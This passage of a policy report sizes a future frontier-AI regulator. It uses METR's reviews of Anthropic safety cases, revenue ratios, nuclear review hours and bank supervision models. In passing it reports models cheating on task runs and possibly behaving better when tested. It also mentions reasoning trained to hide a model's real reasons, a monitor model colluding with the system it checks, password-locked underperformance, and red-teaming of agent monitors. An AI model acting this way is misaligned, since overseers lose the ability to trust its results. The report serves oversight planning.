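If the team had four people, which is a guess, the reviews took at most about 10, 3 and 7.5 person-months. The real figures were probably lower, because the reviewers spent part of each period waiting for replies. But these estimates exclude earlier work the reviewers relied on, such as METR's measurements of what the models could do.

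A full safety case would cover more than METR reviewed. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and says it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. If each of three areas (loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks) took 3 to 10 person-months, judging the whole case would take 9 to 30 person-months. This estimate depends on the guess about the team's size. It is close to the worksheet's 4.5 to 24, but it makes the bottom of the worksheet's range look too low for a complete review.

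The number of people and the time they took are both public for one piece of testing work. A single METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. That is about 110 hours for part of one developer's security, which is at least compatible with the 300 to 750 hours the worksheet allows for all the cybersecurity tests.

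### Where the time goes

Much of the work in these reviews was asking questions and reading revised drafts. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted copy and an internal review, and asked for more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. After Anthropic revised the report, the reviewers reread it and withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones.

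Checking a single claim can take a lot of work. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with all five. METR asked about those conversations and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also obtained the survey form and found that the lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, so even a unanimous result would have left a lot of room for risk.

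In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the models. Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can train a model to leave out its real reasons. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

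A regulator would probably want to check more than METR could. The reviewers planned structured interviews with Anthropic employees to test the checklist answers, but had completed only one by the time they finished. They also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into the models. A regulator with a legal right to interview staff and inspect records could do both, but the review would take more hours. Anthropic said that more discussion and time could have resolved some of its disagreements with its reviewers, but that it preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

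The reviews of Opus 4.6 also drew on evidence from public use, which a licensing regulator wouldn't have. The public had been using the model for weeks before METR finished its sabotage review and for months before it finished the review on automated research. Those weeks had passed without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities, and METR says it would otherwise have been less confident that the risk of sabotage was very low. On automated research, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of outside evidence, including the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. Without the outside evidence, the reviewers would probably have asked for much more information.

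A licensing regulator has to decide before release, when nobody outside the developer has much experience with the model, so it would have to ask for that extra information every time. This is the strongest reason to think each decision would take more work than METR's reviews suggest.

### Cheaper repeat reviews

A second review of the same family of models should take less time than the first, because the reviewers already know the developer's methods and the structure of its argument. METR's sabotage review took ten weeks for Opus 4 and three for Opus 4.6. The later report had much the same structure, with eight routes to catastrophe instead of nine, and the reviewers judged its redactions by the same criteria.

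Familiarity explains only part of the saving. The 2025 report was a pilot, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. The review of automated research took more than seven weeks, even though it covered only one section of a report and drew on information from the previous review. The number of weeks a review takes seems to depend as much on the exchange of drafts and questions as on the amount of material.

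Reviewers can also carry over only so much from one model to the next. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to count as evidence. METR disagreed, based on its own tests and on confidential information about the training, and said the changes might be too significant for strong reassurance. A regulator could review a minor update quickly, but it would first have to find out how much had changed.

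Suppose a full review takes 10 person-months of judging and a repeat review takes three, the same ratio as METR's ten weeks and three weeks. A leading developer with two flagships and four lesser releases a year would then need 32 person-months of judging, instead of the 60 needed for six full reviews. The saving could be larger for minor updates, but the ratio is based on only the two METR reviews.

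### Harder tests for 2026 models

But safety cases for more capable models take more work to review. In its 2025 report, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits, so the company turned to the survey of employees. METR thinks it is still feasible to build tests that show the upper limit of what current models can do, and recommends them over surveys.

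Such tests would take many hours of skilled work. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to find the limits of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. If a test set had 20 tasks of 100 hours each, having one skilled person do each task once, for comparison with the model, would take 2,000 hours, or about 13 person-months. That exceeds the worksheet's minimum for the whole search for hidden capabilities, and it doesn't include designing the tasks or running the model. Testers could spread these hours over several models by reusing the tasks, until the tasks became too easy to find the models' limits.

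The results also need more checking than they used to. When METR measured the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could do, it found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the detection methods differed. The reviewers also worried that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. A reviewer who relies on the scores alone could miss both problems, so somebody has to read the records of individual runs.

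AI tools could do some of the routine reading, which would save hours. Anthropic already uses a language model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, and staff did a basic check of those by hand. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews of this kind, ideally with people verifying their judgements, because a single model may miss something or cooperate with the system it is checking. The regulator would still need people who understand the evidence well enough to notice when the tools are wrong.

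## What size follows from the revenue of the AI industry?

If the AI industry had as many government auditors per dollar of revenue as the American medical device industry, a US regulator would have needed about 160 auditors in 2024 and would need about 770 in late 2026. At aviation's ratio, the figures would be about 720 and 3,400. Stein and colleagues calculated the 2024 figures this way and checked them against the expert worksheet. This kind of top-down estimate is quick to make because most regulators publish their staff numbers. But it relies on rough guesses about what those staff do, and it assumes that a regulator's work grows in proportion to the industry's sales.

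### How the method works

Stein and colleagues began by finding the units of each regulator that audit companies. They used web searches, organisation charts and ChatGPT, and confirmed ChatGPT's answers with a web search. They then took staff numbers from budget documents and workforce plans, counting people who collect or judge evidence and leaving out those who write the rules. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

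**auditors for AI = (auditors at the existing regulator ÷ revenue of the industry it audits) × revenue of the AI industry**

The paper puts the AI industry's revenue at $25 billion, the data company Statista's figure for generative AI in the United States in 2024. For medical devices, for example, it counts 1,207 FTE at the FDA and $184.61 billion of industry revenue, or 6.54 FTE per billion dollars. Multiplying by 25 gives 164 FTE, and the paper gives a range of 100 to 200.

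| What the regulator audits | Auditing FTE | Revenue ($ billion) | FTE per $ billion | Result for a $25 billion AI industry | Range in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,667 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 723 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.61 | 6.54 | 164 | 100–200 |
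| Radio devices | 8 | 33.54 | 0.24 | 6 | under 30 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.19 | 5 | under 30 |

The highest ratio is about 350 times the lowest, so the answer depends mostly on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors, such as possible harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying safety and the dominance of the largest firms. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical devices 2.29 and securities ratings 1.5. Because AI's dangers were so uncertain, its average was anywhere from 1.7, close to securities ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity.

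They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States will need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks and market concentration stay high. They also warned that demand for audits does not necessarily rise with the size of the AI industry.

### Checking the ratios

The printed nuclear ratio of 66.67 FTE per billion dollars doesn't match its inputs. Dividing 36 FTE by $0.36 billion gives 100, which would mean 2,500 staff for AI, well above the printed range. The 36 FTE cover three duties at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with 12 FTE each: supporting the cybersecurity programme, the fitness-for-duty programme, which includes drug and alcohol testing of plant workers, and force-on-force inspection, which uses mock attacks to test the guards. An earlier version may have counted only two of these duties, since 24 FTE would give 66.67. Counting only the 12 FTE for cybersecurity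 gives a ratio of 33 and about 830 staff.

A bigger problem is that the $0.36 billion is an estimate of the American market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, not the plants' revenue. Stein and colleagues derived it from a worldwide figure for the whole energy sector by assuming how demand divides between industries and countries. The power-grid ratio has the same kind of denominator. To compare like with like, one would multiply each ratio by what AI developers spend on cybersecurity. If that were 2% of $25 billion (an invented share), even the printed nuclear ratio would give only about 33 auditors, and they would cover security alone. Neither ratio is much use for sizing a whole regulator.

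The aviation ratio depends on an assumption about how the FAA's staff divide their time. Where a document gave no staff numbers for individual tasks, Stein and colleagues generally listed the tasks and split the staff evenly between them. The FAA's Flight Standards division had 5,140 FTE and three areas of responsibility, so they assigned a third of the staff to the area that includes certification and inspection. One of that area's five activities was enforcement, which they did not count as auditing, so they removed a fifth of its staff, leaving 1,370. The Aircraft Certification division had 1,354 FTE and six tasks, two of which counted as auditing. This added 452, for a total of 1,822.

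The estimate of 723 AI auditors assumes that the three areas take equal time, which the FAA's figures don't show. If certification and inspection took half of Flight Standards' time, the method would give about 1,000 auditors, and if they took a sixth, about 450.

Flight Standards may not belong in the calculation. It oversees airlines, pilots and repair stations, while Aircraft Certification approves designs and checks production, which is closer to licensing an AI model. The $63 billion is American revenue from commercial aircraft and doesn't seem to include airlines' ticket sales. Without Flight Standards, the ratio falls from 28.92 to 7.2 FTE per billion dollars, and the result for AI falls from 723 FTE to about 180, close to the 164 from medical devices.

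The medical-device ratio also has weaknesses, though they seem smaller. Stein and colleagues assumed that the relevant office had 64% of the staff of the FDA's device centre because it had 64% of the centre's leadership positions. Counting all 1,887 people at the centre would raise the result for AI from 164 staff to 256. The staff number is also from 2018, while the revenue is a projection for 2024, so any hiring in between would make the true ratio higher.

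The radio-device calculation also mistakenly divides American staff by worldwide revenue, but this makes no practical difference. Using only the 29% of revenue that the paper attributes to the United States would raise the result from 6 auditors to 21, which is still under 30.

### The same calculation with 2026 revenue

AI revenue has grown so much since the paper came out that OpenAI and Anthropic alone now bring in about $118 billion a year, 4.7 times the figure that Stein and colleagues used for the whole American industry. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) describes a securities filing that puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.96 billion for the three months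 to September, which multiplied by four is about $68 billion a year.

The table applies the ratios to both revenues. One ratio is based on the 50 staff enforcing the EU's rules for large online platforms, an industry with revenue of 14 billion. Stein and colleagues calculated this ratio but left it out of their comparison because it was European.

| Ratio | FTE per $ billion | At $25 billion | At $118 billion |
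|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity, as printed | 66.67 | 1,670 | 7,900 |
| Aviation | 28.92 | 720 | 3,400 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 13.58 | 340 | 1,600 |
| Aviation, without Flight Standards | 7.2 | 180 | 850 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 160 | 770 |
| EU online platforms | 3.57 | 90 | 420 |
| Securities ratings | 0.19 | 5 | 22 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the $25 billion covers American revenue from generative AI, while the $118 billion is two companies' worldwide sales. If half of those sales were American, the right-hand column would be twice as large as it should be. But that column also leaves out every other developer, including Google and Meta, which makes it too small.

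Reported revenue is also an unstable basis for a staffing plan. In September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But the company told investors that same month that it was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language report on its results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives actual revenue for July to September, equivalent to $40 billion a year. At aviation's ratio, OpenAI alone would account for about 2,000 auditors using the first figure, 1,400 using the second and 1,200 using the third.

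The estimate also depends on how companies count revenue. According to the same Russian report, Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Each $10 billion difference in counted revenue changes the estimate by about 290 auditors at the aviation ratio, or 65 at the medical device ratio.

### Does the work grow with the revenue?

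Anthropic's history is a good test of sizing a regulator by revenue. The company's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At aviation's ratio, it would have needed 11 government auditors in 2024, about 130 in 2025 and nearly 2,000 in late 2026. Its models became more capable over those years and take longer to review, but it did not release anything like 175 times as many models.

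The number of developers has hardly changed. Stein and colleagues assumed six firms when they estimated how concentrated the AI market was. California's thresholds cover about five in 2026, and twelve are above the EU's compute threshold, which is still only double the number Stein and colleagues assumed. A regulator that reviews safety cases has to read one for each covered release, whether the model earns $1 billion or $50 billion.

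Aviation's ratio gives odd results at 2026 revenues. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 2,000 auditors would be more than one for every three employees. At the middle workload of about 50 decisions a year, 3,400 auditors could spend 680 person-months on each decision, more than the worksheet's upper limit for a regulator that runs every test itself. That is hard to justify, even though some auditors would be supervising developers between decisions.

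Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively. If it sold the same service to the same customers for half the price, its revenue would halve, and it would get half as many auditors under this method. OpenAI also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At aviation's ratio, the regulator would have to hire about 2,000 more people in a year for that one company. A developer that gave away the weights of a dangerous model might earn almost nothing from it, and so add almost nothing to the estimate.

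### What revenue does measure

Revenue is a reasonable measure of how widely people use AI, and a failure can do more damage when more people use it. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use could affect all of them at once. The regulator might therefore want a more thorough review before release, even though the number of decisions would be the same.

Revenue is also a decent guide to the regulatory work that grows with the number of customers. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. The number of these customers grew about twelvefold while the company's revenue grew thirteenfold. More customers probably means more incidents to investigate, and if the law also licensed businesses that build on frontier models, as ControlAI proposes, many of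 these customers could need licences of their own.

The industry's ability to pay is another argument for scaling the regulator with revenue. If an auditor costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office, equipment and support, then 3,400 auditors would cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of the two companies' revenue, and 770 would cost about $230 million. Both companies are losing money on their operations. CNA reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went back to an operating loss that quarter. Even so, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, so it could afford its share of a large regulator. But the ability to pay fees doesn't determine how many people the work requires.

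So part of a regulator's work should grow with revenue and part should not. No regulator has done this work for AI long enough to show the proportions, but Anthropic's hiring gives a rough idea of how staff can grow more slowly than revenue. In the year to September 2026, its headcount grew by about 170% while its revenue grew by about 1,200%. If a regulator's staff grew in the same way, in proportion to revenue to the power of 0.39, a 4.7-fold rise in revenue would require only 1.8 times as many auditors. The medical-device estimate would then rise from 164 to about 300, and the aviation estimate without Flight Standards from 180 to about 330. One unusual company in one unusual year is weak evidence, but this result seems more plausible than either no growth or growth in direct proportion to revenue, which would give about 770 or 850. These estimates cover only auditors, and the regulator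 would also need people to write rules, enforce them and run the organisation.

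## What do nuclear, aviation, drug and bank regulators use per licence?

If the five leading AI developers each had as many dedicated supervisors as the largest American banks, a regulator would need 75 to 100 supervisors. If reviewing a new flagship model took as many hours as reviewing an application for a permit to build a new type of nuclear plant, 17 flagships a year would require about 320 reviewers. These estimates are based on staff per company and hours per application, so unlike the estimates scaled from revenue, they don't rise when a developer sells more of the same product. But their accuracy depends on how comparable developers are to banks and models are to reactors.

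### Four regulators compared

| Regulator | Staff | Yearly budget | What it oversees | Per licensee | Hours per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2027 request | 2,606 | $892 million | 54 power plants, and users of radioactive materials | 48 staff per plant | 28,500 for a recent construction permit |
| FAA, Aircraft Certification Service, 2023 | over 1,400 | — | Aircraft designs | — | — |
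| FDA, medical product safety, 2024 | — | $4.6 billion | About 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities | $115,000 per facility | — |
| Federal Reserve, teams for the largest banks, 2014 | 120–160 | — | 8 bank holding companies | 15–20 staff per bank | Supervision doesn't depend on applications |

The nuclear figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fiscal year 2027 budget request to Congress, according to Hill Heat's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). The request cuts 196 FTE, or 7%, from the previous year's budget. Some senators wondered whether a smaller agency could maintain its high standards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The budget works out to about $342,000 per employee, which covers all of the agency's spending.

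The figure of 48 staff per plant is too high because the NRC also regulates radioactive materials and waste. ANS's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* puts the reactor safety programme at $460.7 million, just over half the budget. If staff are split in the same proportion, about 1,350 work on reactors, or 25 per plant. At 25 to 48 staff per developer, an AI regulator would need 125 to 240 people for five developers and 300 to 580 for twelve.

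*Certified Safe* reports that over 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts work in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service. They perform and oversee the certification of new aircraft types, and each type takes thousands of hours of test flights. An AI regulator overseeing five to twenty developers would struggle to justify a larger technical staff unless it ran most of the tests itself.

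### What a reactor review takes

The NRC can count the hours its staff spend on a review, whereas AI experts have had to guess how many an AI review would take. *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists the hours for completed NRC reviews. A design certification approves a standard reactor design, an early site permit approves a location, and a combined licence lets a company build and run a plant.

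The table adds two of the NRC's advance estimates for single reviews. *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025) gives the estimate for a permit to build the Long Mott plant. The other estimate is for a topical report, a document on one method that a company can cite in later applications. The reactor company X-energy submitted this one, which covers how to calculate the spread of radioactive material in the air and the resulting doses. The last column gives the number of reviewers needed to complete 17 such reviews in a year if each reviewer works 1,500 hours. The middle workload has 17 flagship models.

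| Review | Staff hours | Person-months | Reviewers for 17 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence amendment, average | 263 | 1.8 | 3 |
| X-energy's topical report, estimate | 580 | 3.9 | 7 |
| *AI safety case, judging only, middle of the expert range* | *1,500* | *10* | *17* |
| Long Mott construction permit, estimate | 28,500 | 190 | 323 |
| Early site permit, average of 6 | 29,104 | 194 | 330 |
| Combined licence, average of 8 sites | 89,261 | 595 | 1,012 |
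| Design certification, average of 6 | 179,395 | 1,196 | 2,033 |

The Long Mott review would take 19 times as long as judging an AI safety case. This is probably both because a reactor application covers far more ground, including earthquakes, cooling systems and effects on the local environment, and because the experts surveyed by Stein and colleagues had a lighter review in mind than the one a reactor gets. If the AI regulator also collected all the evidence itself, it would need 8,100 to 68,600 hours per model. That range includes the Long Mott figure, but NRC staff mostly assess what the applicant sends them.

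The reactor company NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent over 2 million hours of labour on its application for a design certification, and that the first phase of the NRC's review took 115,000 hours. That is about one hour of review for every 17 hours of the applicant's work, not counting the later phases of the review. If AI reviews had a similar ratio, a safety case that took 1,500 hours to judge would have taken the developer about 26,000 hours to prepare, the equivalent of 17 people working for a year.

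The NRC's figures also show that review hours remain hard to predict even after decades of practice. The longest combined licence review took four times as many hours as the shortest, and amendments took between 30 and 1,819 hours. The NRC says costs vary with the quality of the application, the complexity of the review and how responsive the applicant is. The top of the AI experts' range for judging a safety case is about five times the bottom, which looks reasonable by comparison.

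An AI update can change what a model is able to do, so reviewing one would probably take a larger share of the original review time than a nuclear amendment does. A nuclear construction permit takes over 100 times as many hours as the average amendment, whereas METR's first sabotage review of Anthropic's models took ten weeks and its second took three. METR's ratio is probably the better guide for AI. If the 34 non-flagship releases a year in the middle workload each took as many hours as the average nuclear amendment, they would need only 6 reviewers in total. At the highest figure recorded for an amendment, they would need about 41.

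The largest AI companies could still afford reviews on the nuclear scale. The NRC charged $317 an hour in fiscal 2024, including indirect costs. At that rate, 1,500 hours of judging would cost a developer about $480,000, and a review that took as many hours as Long Mott's would cost about $9 million.

### Hours that the estimates leave out

These hours understate the cost of a licence. The NRC also spends an average of $5.02 million on contractors per combined licence. At the NRC's own hourly rate, that would buy about 15,800 more hours, adding 18% to the staff time. The Long Mott estimate also leaves out staff time spent on the hearing, and the table of completed reviews leaves out staff time spent on discussions before the application.

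The permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming shows how much work can fall outside the main review. According to the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025), staff held a public meeting and carried out a readiness assessment before the company applied in March 2024. They reviewed 13 of TerraPower's topical reports alongside the application. If each report took as long to review as the X-energy report, these reviews added about 7,500 hours. An independent advisory committee held five days of subcommittee meetings on the plant and then a full meeting before endorsing the permit.

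Topical reports would be useful for an AI regulator to copy. If a developer had a method for testing whether its models help novices make biological weapons, the regulator could review the method once, set limits on its use, and let the developer cite it in every later safety case. Reviewers would then only have to check that the developer had followed the method and that it still suited the new model. This would save less review work than in nuclear engineering if models became too capable for the tests within a year or two, as often happens.

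A construction permit also has to be followed by an operating licence. The NRC staff made no finding on the safety of any specific design feature at Kemmerer, because the company didn't ask for one and still needs that second licence. The advisory committee listed several questions for the later review, including sodium fires, earthquake resistance and whether tests confirm the passive cooling design. The nearest equivalent in AI licensing would be permission to train a model, which a regulator would have to give before anyone could test the finished model. So the 28,500 hours for Long Mott may be a better estimate for one of several decisions about a model than for all of them.

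The NRC says it has lowered its staff-hour estimates for projects by roughly 35% while still meeting safety standards, and that it finished the Kemmerer review nine months early and 11% under budget. The Kemmerer staff relied on a small core team, made more use of audits, shortened their documents, and sent lawyers only the parts with the greatest legal risk. A 35% cut would reduce a review like Long Mott's to about 18,500 hours, and 17 of them a year would need 210 reviewers instead of 323. The Long Mott estimate may already include some of this reduction, because the NRC made it 18 days after the executive order that led to many of the changes.

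The NRC employs thousands of people, mainly for work other than approving new plants. Kemmerer was the first commercial reactor it had approved for construction in nearly a decade, according to the NRC (2026). During those years, its staff inspected existing plants, reviewed amendments and renewals, and did research. An AI regulator would receive new applications more steadily, but it too might need more people to monitor the companies it has already licensed than to decide on new licences.

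### The FDA's 30,000 products

*Certified Safe* argues that an AI regulator "would hardly require a comparable budget" to the FDA's, because it would have so few frontier models to cover. In 2024 the FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products. It used this to oversee around 30,000 products and 40,000 production and development facilities.

This is surely correct, but it doesn't narrow the answer much. At the NRC's cost per employee, $4.6 billion would pay for about 13,400 people, more than any of the estimates scaled from revenue. An AI regulator a tenth of that size would still have over 1,300 staff.

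Dividing the budget by the 30,000 products the FDA oversees gives a misleading estimate of what an AI regulator would need. The result is about $153,000 per product, so 51 AI releases a year would cost $7.8 million, enough for 23 people. But the 30,000 include about 20,000 prescription drugs, many of which the FDA approved long ago. A new drug needs far more of the agency's time than one that has been in pharmacies for 20 years, and nearly all of an AI regulator's cases would be new.

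If half of the $4.6 billion went on 1,000 major applications a year (the half and the 1,000 are invented for illustration), each application would cost $2.3 million. At that rate, 51 applications would cost $117 million, enough for about 340 people, which is 15 times the estimate based on the average over all products.

The regulator would handle few AI applications at once, as *Certified Safe* expects, but each would need its own team. With 51 reviewable releases a year and two months per review, it would have eight or nine reviews in progress at any time, enough work for a medium-sized agency.

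The FDA is a better guide to funding. In 2024, company fees paid for $2.4 billion of its medical product work, slightly more than half of the total. These fees can generally be spent only on specific goals, such as making approval less burdensome. An AI regulator funded on similar terms might find it easier to hire reviewers than inspectors, because companies want reviews to go faster.

### A team for each company

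Bank supervision is continuous, unlike a licence application. Supervisors of large American banks spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the banks send them on their business and risks. They also meet people at the bank, from board members to specialists, and plan a programme of closer examinations each year. They mostly check whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, but they look at the underlying data themselves if a question is especially important or the bank's account of it seems inadequate.

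In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2015, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). A dedicated team gets to know one company's systems and key people well, which would be difficult for inspectors who visited a different company every month. The NRC goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at the nuclear plants.

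Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta need supervision, by which he means regulatory staff with powers to gather information and wide discretion in how they use them. He thinks governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the risks of so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. In his view, frontier AI meets all three conditions. He has in mind supervisors who could stop or delay a model's release, order changes to the model, or have it withdrawn.

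An AI supervision team could start with a developer's risk management, then review logs of its models' actions, the models' written reasoning, and the results of internal safety tests. The team could try to repeat any test whose result seemed surprising. A regulator that only reviewed applications might not hear about the theft or internal misuse of an unreleased model until months later.

Supervision on this scale is expensive, so regulators reserve it for industries with few companies and very costly accidents. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight banks in the Federal Reserve's most closely supervised group. The number of leading AI developers is similar to the number of banks. Applying the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 staff per bank to AI gives these totals:

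| Developers with a dedicated team | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| 5 leading developers | 75–100 |
| 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP | 180–240 |
| 20, including open-weight developers close behind | 300–400 |

A regulator could also give full teams to the five leading developers and smaller teams to the other seven. Assuming five supervisors for each smaller team, the twelve developers would need 110 to 135 supervisors in total. At the NRC's cost per employee, a team of 20 would cost about $6.8 million a year.

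Under this arrangement, supervision would take much more work than reviewing applications. A supervisory team of 15 to 20 people would work 22,500 to 30,000 hours a year, about as many as the NRC expected the Long Mott review to take. Judging the safety cases of a leading developer that releases two flagships and four lesser models would take about 4,800 hours a year, assuming repeat reviews take less time. A supervisory team that already knows the developer's methods could also review its applications faster.

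Fifteen to 20 supervisors is likely to be a minimum for banks, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also stations its own examiners at large banks. The Federal Reserve also does "horizontal" examinations, which look at the same problem in several banks at once and became more important after the 2008 financial crisis. But AI developers are still fairly small. A team of 20 at Anthropic would mean one supervisor for every 265 employees, whereas aviation's revenue ratio implied one for every three.

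Guarding against supervisors becoming too friendly with the company they oversee would also take extra staff. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, having other organisations check their work, and doing more horizontal examinations. In a team of 20 with a five-year limit, about four people would be new each year. If each took six months to learn the job, the team would lose two person-years of work a year, or 10% of its capacity.

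### How AI differs from reactors, aircraft and banks

The FAA has thousands of specific conditions for certifying large passenger aircraft. One requires a way for a flight attendant to get into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Reviewers can check most conditions like these without debating what "safe enough" means.

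AI has no such list of conditions. *Certified Safe* describes the difficulty of writing one as perhaps the biggest threat to licensing, because the risks are poorly understood and a list based on past accidents could miss a new kind of harm. A model that met every condition could still be dangerous if several small failures combined. The conditions would also have to differ between a model anyone can download and one a company uses only internally. AI reviewers would have nothing comparable to the more than a century of data on harms that drug reviewers can use to estimate the chance of heart problems.

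The regulator probably needs more staff in its early years because of the lack of standards. Each application has fewer conditions to check, but reviewers have to think harder about each one, and other staff have to write the standards at the same time. *Certified Safe* points out that a regulator would also collect private experiments and results from past models. These could reduce the hours per review if they remained relevant to newer models.

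Licensing the release of a model avoids the work of reviewing a physical site. NRC review hours include an environmental assessment, and for Kemmerer the staff also had to consider alternative sites, consult Native American tribes and assess the location's vulnerability to terrorist attack. AI supervisors could also do most of their work remotely, as British bank supervisors tend to do. They would need to visit the developer for tests that require access to the model's internals, because sending the regulator a copy would create another place it could be stolen from. If the law also licensed data centres, as ControlAI proposes, the regulator would need some inspectors to visit them.

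AI products also change more than reactors do, which adds work because the regulator has to keep making decisions. The company behind Kemmerer expects to apply for a 40-year operating licence. Spread over 40 years, the average combined licence review comes to about 2,200 hours a year. The 4,800 hours a year for judging a leading AI developer's releases is more than twice that, even though reviewing a single flagship takes about a sixtieth of the time of a full combined licence review.

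The regulator would also have to check that the released model is the one it approved. Developers can swap models more easily than reactor operators can swap reactors, and researchers have shown that a model can imitate a less capable one unless the user enters a password. *Certified Safe* discusses technical ways to verify how a model was trained, and identity codes like those the FDA requires on medical devices. This work requires specialists whom a nuclear or bank regulator mostly wouldn't need.

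The pace of AI releases may have the largest effect on staffing. The NRC (2025) aims to decide on new advanced reactors within 18 months. A 28,500-hour review would occupy about 11 people full time over that period, but finishing it in two months would take 95. If two flagship models were released in the same week, reviewing both in two months would take 190 people.

A short deadline also limits how much a bigger team can achieve. The NRC's schedule for Long Mott gives the applicant 30 days to answer each request for more information. At that pace, a two-month AI review would have time for only one exchange of questions and answers, and perhaps part of a second. A developer would have to reply within days, and the regulator would need staff who already knew the company well enough to ask the right questions in the first round. This favours permanent teams over reviewers who start from scratch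 with each application, even if permanent teams cost more between releases.

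## What totals have officials and researchers proposed?

In the EU, proposals for enforcing the rules on advanced AI models range from 150 to a little over 200 staff. The best-known American figure is about $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests these models, which would pay for about 290 people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) cost per employee. Most of these figures are based on a comparison with another body or on one person's judgement. All of them are for bodies that test models or enforce rules, and a licensing regulator might need a quite different staff and budget.

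### The European figures

The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to fix problems or, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that the office can appoint independent experts from a scientific panel to evaluate models. The office's staff total could therefore leave out some of the people who collect evidence.

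Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called in December 2024 for more than 200 staff in the EU AI Office's compliance and AI safety units (A2 and A3) by the end of 2025 (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). At the time, the whole office had about 85 people, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act.

Voss based his figure on the size of other teams. The Commission had promised that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would reach 200 staff by the end of 2025, and he wanted the same ambition for AI. He also pointed out that the UK's institute had over 150 staff and no law to implement. He did not estimate how many models the two units would examine or how long each examination would take. He expected most of the capacity to go to the most advanced models, which implies between 100 and 200 people for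 them.

Both of Voss's comparisons depend on their timing. Stein and colleagues, in estimates from the same year, counted only 50 staff enforcing the platform rules. The UK institute had grown to around 250 by August 2025, eight months after Voss wrote, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

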